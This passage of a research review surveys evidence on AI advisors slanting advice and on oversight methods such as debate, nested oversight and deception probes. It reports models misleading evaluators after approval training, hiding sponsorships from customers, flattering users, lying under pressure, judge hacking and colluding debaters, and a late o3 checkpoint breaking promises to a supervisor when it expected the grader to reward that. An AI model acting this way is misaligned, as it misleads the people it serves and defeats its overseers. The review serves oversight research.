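After the training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, although the share of correct answers barely rose. Evaluators who checked programs made more mistakes even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain the mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, it misled evaluators far less often, so the problem came mainly from what the training rewarded.

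Unlike the judges in consultancy, these evaluators could read the passage, but they had only three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. A funding committee with hundreds of pages of annexes is in a similar position. The result is weaker evidence about today's advisors, because the models were small and developers may now use more careful evaluators. But it shows how advice can become harder to check even though nobody gave the model an aim.

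### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems debate before a judge who knows less than they do. Each system argues for a different answer and tries to expose flaws in the other's case. The proposal works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Very short debates didn't help judges in early tests, but longer debates with certified quotations did. Four experiments with human judges now support debate as a method. The most recent, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debater and consultant on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. No text was hidden from the judges, so the advisor's only advantage was that it knew more.

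| Experiment | Judges | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisors | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

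In every row, human judges did nine or ten points better after debate than after consultancy. The latest result, from Carro and colleagues, is less certain than this consistency suggests. Their debate group started at 41%, worse than guessing, while their consultancy group started at 51%, so part of the debate group's improvement may reflect an unlucky start. With fewer than a hundred judges in each group, chance could also explain the nine-point gap in final scores.

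Debate seems to help because an opponent with access to the evidence can reveal what the other side leaves out. Khan and colleagues examined failed debates and found that the most common cause, in 67% of them, was a poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer. More capable debaters could correct this, and accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive. In the funding case, a second advisor with the annexes and a reason to oppose the data centre would probably quote the grid operator's letter, and any member could then look it up.

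Some of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides rather than from the two sides arguing with each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where separate consultants made the case for each answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the finished transcript.

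### What debate costs when the advisor is usually right

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is wrong so often. Let w be the share of questions on which a single advisor argues for the wrong answer. With the pooled figures from Rahman and colleagues' experiment,

accuracy with one advisor = 0.84 × (1 − w) + 0.37 × w

Judges were right 70% of the time after debate, so a single advisor does better whenever it is wrong on fewer than about 30% of questions (w < 0.30). If it were wrong on 5%, judges would be right about 82% of the time. A ministry comparing average accuracy would then drop the second advisor as an unnecessary expense.

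But a misaligned advisor's errors aren't random. If the 5% were the data centre decisions, the committee would get those right 37% of the time with one advisor and 70% with two. Debate therefore protects against a misaligned advisor more than it improves advice in general, and a ministry might reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

Kenton and colleagues found this trade-off when they let one AI choose which answer to defend and had an opponent argue for the other. Compared with a lone consultant that also chose its own answer, this setup made AI judges somewhat less accurate when the first AI chose the right answer and much more accurate when it chose the wrong one.

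Across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, their AI judges always did better with debate than with ordinary consultancy. The results were weaker when debate was compared with a judge answering alone. Debate helped most when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, and little or not at all when everyone had the same information. Even in the tasks with an article, judges did best when they could read it themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

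### Committees and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested groups, which are closer to a funding committee. After reading a debate, people in groups of two to four discussed the question with a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. Combining individual votes worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to more confident judges, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. This is a reason for committees to have members record their votes and confidence before discussion.

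Judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up 65% of the total. Carro and colleagues found a weaker effect, with 74% accuracy at the same threshold. A committee could settle the confident cases and send the rest back for more investigation, provided its judges are as well calibrated as those in these experiments.

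AI judges are cheaper than people but less dependable. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could give them little new information. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o debaters, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

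Panels of AI judges can also share a mistake. Carro and colleagues built panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. Copies with true beliefs gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time when they were in the minority, while minority copies with false beliefs adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and backgrounds, minority members gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured the truth. A ministry using an AI panel to check its advisor should therefore avoid building the panel from copies of one model.

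### Oversight across a capability gap

These experiments compare methods at roughly one level of capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines what happens as the supervised system becomes more capable than its overseer. It treats oversight as a game between two AI systems and rates them by Elo, the rating method used in chess. Each system has one rating for its general capability and another for its skill at the oversight game.

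If the overseer's rating in the game is lower by d points, its chance of winning is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general capability may not produce a 400-point gap in game skill. Very weak systems can't play the game at all, so small gains in capability don't improve their skill. Above that level, skill rises linearly with capability and eventually levels off. If skill rises half as fast as capability, a 400-point gap in capability becomes a 200-point gap in skill, and the overseer wins 24% of the time.

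Engels used these curves to study "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For a total general gap of 400 points, the success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code, where one side hides a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
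| Wargames | 9.4% |

An invented example shows how nesting can help. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with capability, but the task favours the checker by 400 points, so a checker of equal general strength wins 91% of the time. Checking across a gap of 400 points in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, all four succeed only 52% of the time. Smaller steps make each check easier, but there are more checks that can fail. Without the checker's advantage, two steps would succeed only 6% of the time, and a single step would be better.

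Debate did much better than the other three games, but it still failed almost half the time, and the success rates for all four fell further with stronger systems. These figures come from contests between AI systems and measure something different from the judges' accuracy in the earlier table. They are most useful as a warning that a result from one capability gap, such as a person judging GPT-4o, may not hold for a far more capable advisor.

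### Recognising deception

A judge might try to detect the deception itself instead of working out the answer, but people do poorly at this. *RogueAI* (2026) reports on a public game, played in 415 sessions over three days in Italy, in which players tried to identify a deceptive AI in conversation. They succeeded 56.6% of the time. The deceptive agent's replies were shorter, more hedged and less helpful, but players didn't use these clues. The conversations were brief, averaging between four and five turns. An overseer who has worked with an advisor for months would have more to compare, though brevity and hedging are poor evidence of deception in a briefing with a strict word limit.

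Much larger experiments at AISI support the same conclusion. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes social deduction games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share secret information if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than people at extracting that information. This shows that an AI can win misplaced trust even when people have a reason to be wary, but the games didn't involve advice on a decision.

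Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, software that inspects a model's internal activity, could detect misleading output that people miss. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at separating bad output from good on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through approval training. Probes that detect deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally.

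Testing a deception detector properly is difficult because researchers need examples they know to be deceptive. Many researchers use fictional scenarios that encourage a model to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the model may just play a character in such a scenario, without intending to make anyone believe something false. A detector could learn to recognise this role-play and still fail to detect an advisor that was trying to mislead its overseer.

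### Checking an answer and finding one

A judge who can check an answer doesn't need to trust the advisor's ability or honesty. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right with one multiplication.

Computer-checked proofs are the most favourable case. An AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a simple, well-tested program confirms that every step follows from the rules. However much skill the proof took to find, the checker needs none of it, and persuasion doesn't affect the result. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and an advisor could steer them by choosing which theorems to prove. But it could not get them to accept a false theorem unless the checker had a fault.

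Most advice leaves more of the checking to people, who make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who checks an AI's claims over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim (call this s) and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly (call this e). A false claim then survives one round with a probability of at most s + e. If the rounds are independent, it survives n of them with a probability of at most

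(s + e)^n

Suppose a check passes half of all false claims and people carry it out incorrectly 10% of the time. One check lets through up to 60% of false claims, five independent checks let through at most 8%, and ten at most 0.6%. Independence matters as much here as it did for the ministry's five approvals, because ten people who look up the same misleading summary have performed only one check.

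Debate can reduce a hard problem to an easy check. Suppose the data centre's budget has 1,024 lines and one debater says the total is wrong. The debaters split the budget in half and each state the total for each half. They must disagree about at least one half, so they split that one again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single line, and the judge needs to check only that line. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had this kind of narrowing in mind. In the experiments with human judges, the judges considered the whole transcript rather than a single disputed point.

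Long-range policy advice is near the opposite extreme, because no calculation can confirm that a rail link will revive a region by 2050. The money will be spent before anyone knows. Whether to build the link also depends on what the ministry values. But such advice usually contains some claims that people can check today, such as construction costs or the date of a grid connection. A debate can reveal those claims, even if the final choice remains a matter of judgement.

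### When an opponent doesn't help

Debate relies on the two sides opposing each other. The debaters in these experiments were told to win, so the results don't show what happens when debaters share an aim. If both preferred the data centre, the one assigned to argue for the flood barrier could deliberately argue badly, much as two advisors with the same bias defeat the cross-checks in economists' models. The judge would have trouble telling this sabotage from an ordinary mistake, because the most common cause of failure in Khan and colleagues' debates was poor use of evidence by the debater with the right answer.

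If human judges reliably favour confident wording or claims that fit their existing beliefs, training debaters to win will also train them to exploit these biases, which researchers call "judge hacking". The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, by a team including Kenton, debate training reduced exploitation of flawed rewards compared with a standard method.

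The decisive step may also be one that the judge can't follow. Suppose an argument for the data centre has 100 steps, and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%. An honest opponent could be fairly sure that the conclusion doesn't follow and still be unable to point to the faulty step. The judge would then think the opponent had no case. Researchers call such cases "obfuscated arguments", and theorists have designed debate rules to deal with them. But the experiments with human judges used questions that a good quotation or a clear explanation could usually settle.

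Michael and colleagues hope that judges who can't follow an argument will report that they are unsure, so that the debate ends in a stalemate instead of a confident mistake. Their own judges only partly met this standard. They were too cautious when moderately confident, but when they said they were 90% to 100% sure, they were right less often than they claimed.

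## Field experiments in everyday use

Field experiments, unlike the experiments described so far, follow people in ordinary use, where they can ignore a chatbot or change the subject. The effects of slanted AI in these experiments have ranged from almost zero to very large.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

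| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift on a two-option question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing by it makes it possible to compare questions with different scales. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to above 64% of it, while a shift of 0.034 moves them above 51%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, the shifts would be about 11 points and 1 point. The larger shift is similar to the effects in the persuasion contests, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

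The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and the comparison used only final answers, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be as large as 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow this range.

Kalla explains the gap by arguing that a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Survey experiments start that conversation for them, and therefore probably overstate the risk to democracies. This explanation is compatible with AI being persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had already found in surveys of 19,145 people that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces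 Political Polarization* (2026), another study of persuasive chatbots, includes the caveat that committed partisans may never seek out such a chatbot outside a controlled setting.

Tadepalli (2026) reached a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, shortly before the eight-week results came out. He argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working in the real world. That absence is weaker evidence than the experiment, because successful covert persuasion might leave no visible trace. The experiment's random assignment would reveal an effect even if no participant noticed it.

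The average alone doesn't show why the covert arguments achieved so little. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take into account two steps in persuasion: people must first receive a message and then accept it. Roughly,

average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

Suppose the policy came up for only one user in ten, and the covert arguments worked as well on those users as an open conversation. The average effect would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiment found. But the average would be the same if the arguments reached everyone and worked a tenth as well. Which explanation is right matters to the funding committee, because all its members receive the briefing. The result is more reassuring for them if people hear covert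 arguments and remain unmoved than if the arguments fail mainly because few people hear them.

### Patients who ask a chatbot before seeing a doctor

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment that they ran for a month in mid-2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. They randomly chose 117 doctors and sent a link to a medical chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with those doctors. The chatbot asked about symptoms and gave general medical information before the visit, and the researchers recorded who used it. The doctors did not know about the experiment. Consultations at the hospital averaged about nine minutes.

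The conversation logs showed a clear slant. The chatbot gave a warning 88% of the time when it discussed antibiotics and 91% of the time when it discussed traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It also raised these subjects far more often than patients did. For example, patients mentioned general medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies.

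Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to developers' concern about legal liability. A developer might be sued over a harmful drug recommendation, but patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. When the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six other models, all six recommended tests much more readily than medication, although their caution about medication varied widely. That variation suggests that design choices affect the advice, but it does not prove that liability is the reason, since warning people about drugs before they have seen a doctor can also be medically sensible.

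The slant carried over into what doctors did:

| Share of visits with | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 pp | −27 pp |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 pp | −13 pp |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 pp | −9 pp |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 pp | +16 pp |

Overall, doctors prescribed something in 87% of visits and ordered a test in 23%. The estimates for users are larger because patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. If the link made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole effect must come from those who used the chatbot, so the estimate for them is 4.6 ÷ 0.171, or about 27. Users were younger than other patients and more often male and employed, so the effect might differ for people who would not choose to use a chatbot.

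Total spending did not change significantly. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant and may not reflect better health.

The consultation changed in less consistent ways. Among surveyed patients who used the chatbot, 81% said they had told their doctor about it. Of the doctors who saw patients with access, 25% said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19% of other doctors. Patients rated communication as slightly less smooth, and the share who intended to follow the doctor's advice fully fell from 90% to 84.5%. However, only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought the medicine or completed the tests their doctors ordered.

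### What the second decision-maker stopped

The chatbot had no access to the prescription system and could reach the doctor only through the patient. The doctor was trained and could refuse any request, but the chatbot still changed what the doctor ordered. In the funding case, an aide who consults the AI advisor before meeting the minister is in much the same position as the patient. The minister might never see the AI's advice but could still hear its warnings and preferences from the aide.

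Whether doctors acted as a safeguard depended partly on their attitudes. Prescriptions fell and tests rose mainly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and both effects were largely absent among doctors who thought patients should strictly follow medical recommendations. Expecting patients to defer therefore protected the decision from the AI's slant, but it would presumably also have kept out useful information from patients. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell more among doctors who had prescribed it most before the experiment, so some of the influence may have corrected overprescribing, a well-documented problem in China.

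This makes the experiment good evidence that slanted advice can get past an expert, but it does little to show that the expert then makes worse decisions. Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients were better or worse off overall. The experiment also cannot show how much of the slant the doctors filtered out, because patients could not write their own prescriptions for comparison.

The researchers also did not include a third group of patients whose chatbot discussed drugs and tests even-handedly, which would have tested directly whether the slant caused the changes. Better-prepared patients might have received fewer prescriptions whatever the chatbot recommended, perhaps because they described their symptoms more clearly. The slant is still a plausible cause, because the changes matched the direction of the advice.

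Experience may help the second decision-maker resist bad advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which experienced doctors resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. Experts could check the AI's explanation against what they already knew, while less experienced users could treat the explanation as part of the evidence. The neurocritical care experiment found no clear benefit from experience, perhaps because deliberate steering is harder to resist than an ordinary mistake.

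The hospital's doctors did not change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, during or after the experiment. This suggests that the AI influenced each decision through the patient rather than by gradually changing the doctor's habits. But chatbot users made up only about 9% of these doctors' online bookings, which may have been too few to change those habits. The share of such patients is probably much higher now. The Chinese newspaper article *先问AI再看医生* ("Ask AI first, then see a doctor", 经济观察报, 2026) cites an August survey of 1,333 people in which 69.7% said they take AI advice to their doctor.

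### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. In one version, the AI tailored its arguments to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred from earlier posts. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025, which caused a severe backlash. Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint was taken down, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

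The comments are still available because Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. Around 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no AI account had, and 75% cited laws, research or other outside sources. Nearly all (93%) disagreed with or corrected the poster at some point, although 73% also conceded something. Earlier research on the forum found that most counter-arguments written by people make no claim to authority. A comparison with human replies in the same threads would be fairer, since the earlier research may have covered different topics.

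These tactics result partly from how the system chose its comments. It generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, AI judges ranked them, and the top-ranked reply went online. The instructions also told the AI not to prioritise ethical considerations. The archive therefore shows what kind of text a process produces when it selects for persuasion and little else, but not whether a model would invent a life story without those instructions. An advisor whose overseers know it is an AI could not claim to be a trauma survivor, but it could cite outside sources just as heavily.

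The experiment's estimates of persuasion deserve much less weight than the text of its comments. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. But the archive does not label each comment with the model or version of the experiment that produced it, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether tailoring made a difference. Forum members also questioned whether the researchers could verify that the accounts they argued with were people rather than other bots. A delta is a public gesture on a forum where people have invited counter-arguments, and it does not show whether the poster still held the new view a week later. The experiment also had no comparable group of posts without AI comments, so nobody can tell how many posters would have changed their minds anyway.

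### Asked and unasked advice

The field experiments' results are more consistent with each other if we compare people who have asked an AI about the issue in question with people who have not. The table includes one laboratory result, from the experiment in which investors chose between two funds.

| Experiment | How the AI's message reached people | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kalla, covert chatbot | The chatbot argued when the topic came up | 1 pp change in policy views |
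| Kalla, open persuasion | Researchers arranged a conversation about the policy | 21 pp change in policy views |
| Chen and colleagues | Patients chose to ask about their own symptoms | 27 pp fewer visits with a prescription, among users |
| Greubel and colleagues | Investors consulted a chatbot about two funds | 29.3 pp fewer correct choices |

These percentages measure different things, so only their rough sizes are comparable. Large effects appeared when the AI addressed a decision the person was about to make, or when researchers had arranged the conversation. Whether the setting was a laboratory or the field seems to matter less, since the hospital's patients were making real decisions and their results were close to the investors'. Attention may not be the whole explanation, because people often hold firm views on economic policy, while few patients arrive with a settled opinion on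 whether they need an antibiotic.

The near-zero result for Kalla's covert chatbot therefore should not reassure the funding committee much about a briefing it asked for. The result is more relevant to another way to steer people, where an advisor consulted about hospitals keeps slipping in remarks about the benefits of data centres. On this evidence, such remarks would probably change few minds.

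Weekly advice might still add up. If about 40% of an AI's effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 80% carries over from one week to the next. Suppose each weekly briefing moves a reader by one point and the shifts add up. After eight briefings the total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷ = 4.2 points

With more briefings, the total shift would approach five points, because old shifts would fade as fast as new ones were added. But shifts may not accumulate this way. Participants' views barely moved in the eight-week experiment, which gave small shifts ample time to add up. However, the policy may have come up too rarely for this to be a proper test.

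The hospital study offers a little evidence that influence can last after a single exposure. Three to six months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot received prescriptions as often as other patients, but their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. That difference was only marginally significant, and some patients may have kept using other AI tools, in which case they received AI advice more than once.

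Repeated advice also leaves a record. Chen and colleagues measured the chatbot's slant using logs from 956 visits, then put the same questions to other models to see how unusual it was. A ministry could do the same with its own advisor. Its records would need to include the model and its instructions, since the comments in the Reddit archive are of limited use without them. To find omissions, the ministry would also have to keep the documents the advisor had read, including the annexes.

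Even with a complete record, a mild slant takes many comparisons to detect. Suppose an honest advisor would favour the data centre in half of all close comparisons, and a slanted one does so in 60%. After 25 comparisons, chance typically moves the figure by ten percentage points either way, so the slant would not stand out. After 400, chance typically moves it by only 2.5 points, so the slant would be obvious. A funder that uses its advisor on thousands of small grants could make 400 close comparisons within a year, but a ministry that funds only a few large projects never would.

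## Evidence on whether models slant advice unprompted

A funder whose advisor favoured data centres in 60% of 400 close comparisons would know that the advice was slanted, but not why. In the experiments with investors and physicians, researchers gave the model its aim. In ordinary use, a slant could come from the operator (the company or public body that deploys the model and writes its standing instructions), from a side effect of training, or from an aim of the model's own.

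| Source of slant | What the advice would favour | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Whatever the operator wants to promote | Reading the instructions, or changing them |
| Side effects of training | Whatever earned reward in training, such as agreeing with the user | Comparing versions from before and after the training |
| An aim of the model's own | The same outcome for different users and operators | A steady tilt that neither instructions nor rewards explain |

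The line between a side effect of training and an aim is blurred, because any aims a model has also come from training. A habit of agreeing with people is only a side effect, but it would look more like an aim if the model kept finding new ways to reach the same outcome when its instructions changed.

### Instructions from the operator

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

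In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, but models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers in the answers. However, when models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and concealed the price 21% of the time.

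| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models, and it almost never described that flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted. But it also disclosed the sponsorship least often, which a test that counted only recommendations would have missed.

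The models' preference for sponsors came from the instructions, because the researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial. It is less clear why the models didn't mention the sponsorship. The operator had asked them to favor sponsors but had not asked them to hide the sponsorship, so they went further than they had to, perhaps only because nobody had told them to disclose it.

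The models adjusted their recommendations to the customer's finances more consistently than to the size of the commission, so they were not simply serving the operator. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest reduced the slant in many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A ministry therefore can't assume that an instruction to be impartial will work, and has to test it on the model it uses.

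Customers had a better remedy, which was to ask first for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. Asking for the table reduced how often the models recommended the sponsored flight, from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. A table puts the two prices side by side, which leaves little room for a slant when price is the main difference. But a table of the ministry's three projects would help only if somebody thought to ask for a column on grid connections.

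Maier and colleagues also found that such measurements are sensitive to how answers are graded. They used a second AI to judge whether each answer disclosed the sponsorship. In their first attempt, this judge could also read the tested model's reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original experiment. A similar mistake in a developer's own tests could make a model look far more open than it is.

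The operator's instructions are the easiest of the three sources of slant to check, because they are written down. A ministry that writes its own instructions can rule them out as a source of slant. If it buys its advisor from a vendor, it would have to insist on seeing the vendor's instructions as well.

### Side effects of training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that slanted its responses in a way nobody had asked for. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it.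 Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

This is strong evidence that training can slant the advice of a widely used model against its developer's wishes. The advice leaned towards what each user already believed, so in the funding case it would have helped the data centre only if the person asking already favoured it. People noticed within days because the flattery was blatant, and a milder version might have lasted much longer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy among leading models over time, so this episode does not show that models are steadily getting worse.

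The ratings people give straight after a conversation may also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Gausen criticises training that optimises for short-term preferences and describes long-running studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

Faulty training data can have a broader effect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, then tested its honesty on other subjects. They first asked it a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed. They then asked again in a situation that pressured it to lie, such as selling a product under investigation for harmful substances. They counted the model as dishonest if its second answer contradicted its first.

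On one set of questions, the model's honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. It was 55.1 after training on correct medical advice and 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. On another set of questions, training on wrong mathematics did not reduce honesty. Mixing 1% wrong medical advice into ordinary training data lowered the honesty score of another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, by 25% and Llama's by 8%.

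Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on conversations that simulated users had rated highly. They report that its deception rate rose from 27.9% with no biased users to 30.5% when 10% of the users were biased, meaning they wanted the AI to endorse something harmful, such as a drinking binge. The percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase is roughly four more deceptive answers, which could easily be chance. The rate reached 36.5% when every user was biased, which is more convincing but much less realistic.

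This training made the models more willing to lie when a situation called for it, but did not give them a preferred outcome. This effect and a separate source of slant can therefore reinforce each other. For example, a vendor's instruction to play down a product's faults might fail with a carefully trained model but succeed with one trained on carelessly chosen data. The developer might not notice the greater willingness to lie, because the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It is uncertain whether the effect is as large in today's leading models, because Hu and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized ones.

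### Pleasing the grader

Recent models get much of their training from a grader, an automatic process that scores their output. A model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. The experiment on honesty worked as follows:

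1. They trained one copy of a version on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents stating the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

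| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 pp |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 pp |

The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it predicted would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests involving conflicts over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training continued, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership instead, the model's choices changed much less over training, so it was not just becoming more responsive to the documents.

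Unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, these versions had received no safety training, and the tests covered coding rather than advice. The trend is still a reason for concern because developers are using much more of this kind of training.

An advisor like the late version would write for whoever it believed was scoring its briefings, and would have no interest in data centres themselves. If the ministry's staff gave high marks to clear, decisive briefings, the advisor might leave out the grid operator's letter because it complicated the case for the project with the most striking benefits. The result would be the same as if the advisor had wanted the data centre, but the ministry could correct it by changing what it rewards. This correction would be much less likely to work if the advisor sought approval only to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding retraining. Højmark and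 colleagues' method does not distinguish between these motives.

### Aims of the model's own

The public evidence on models' own aims comes mostly from developers and the evaluators they invite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

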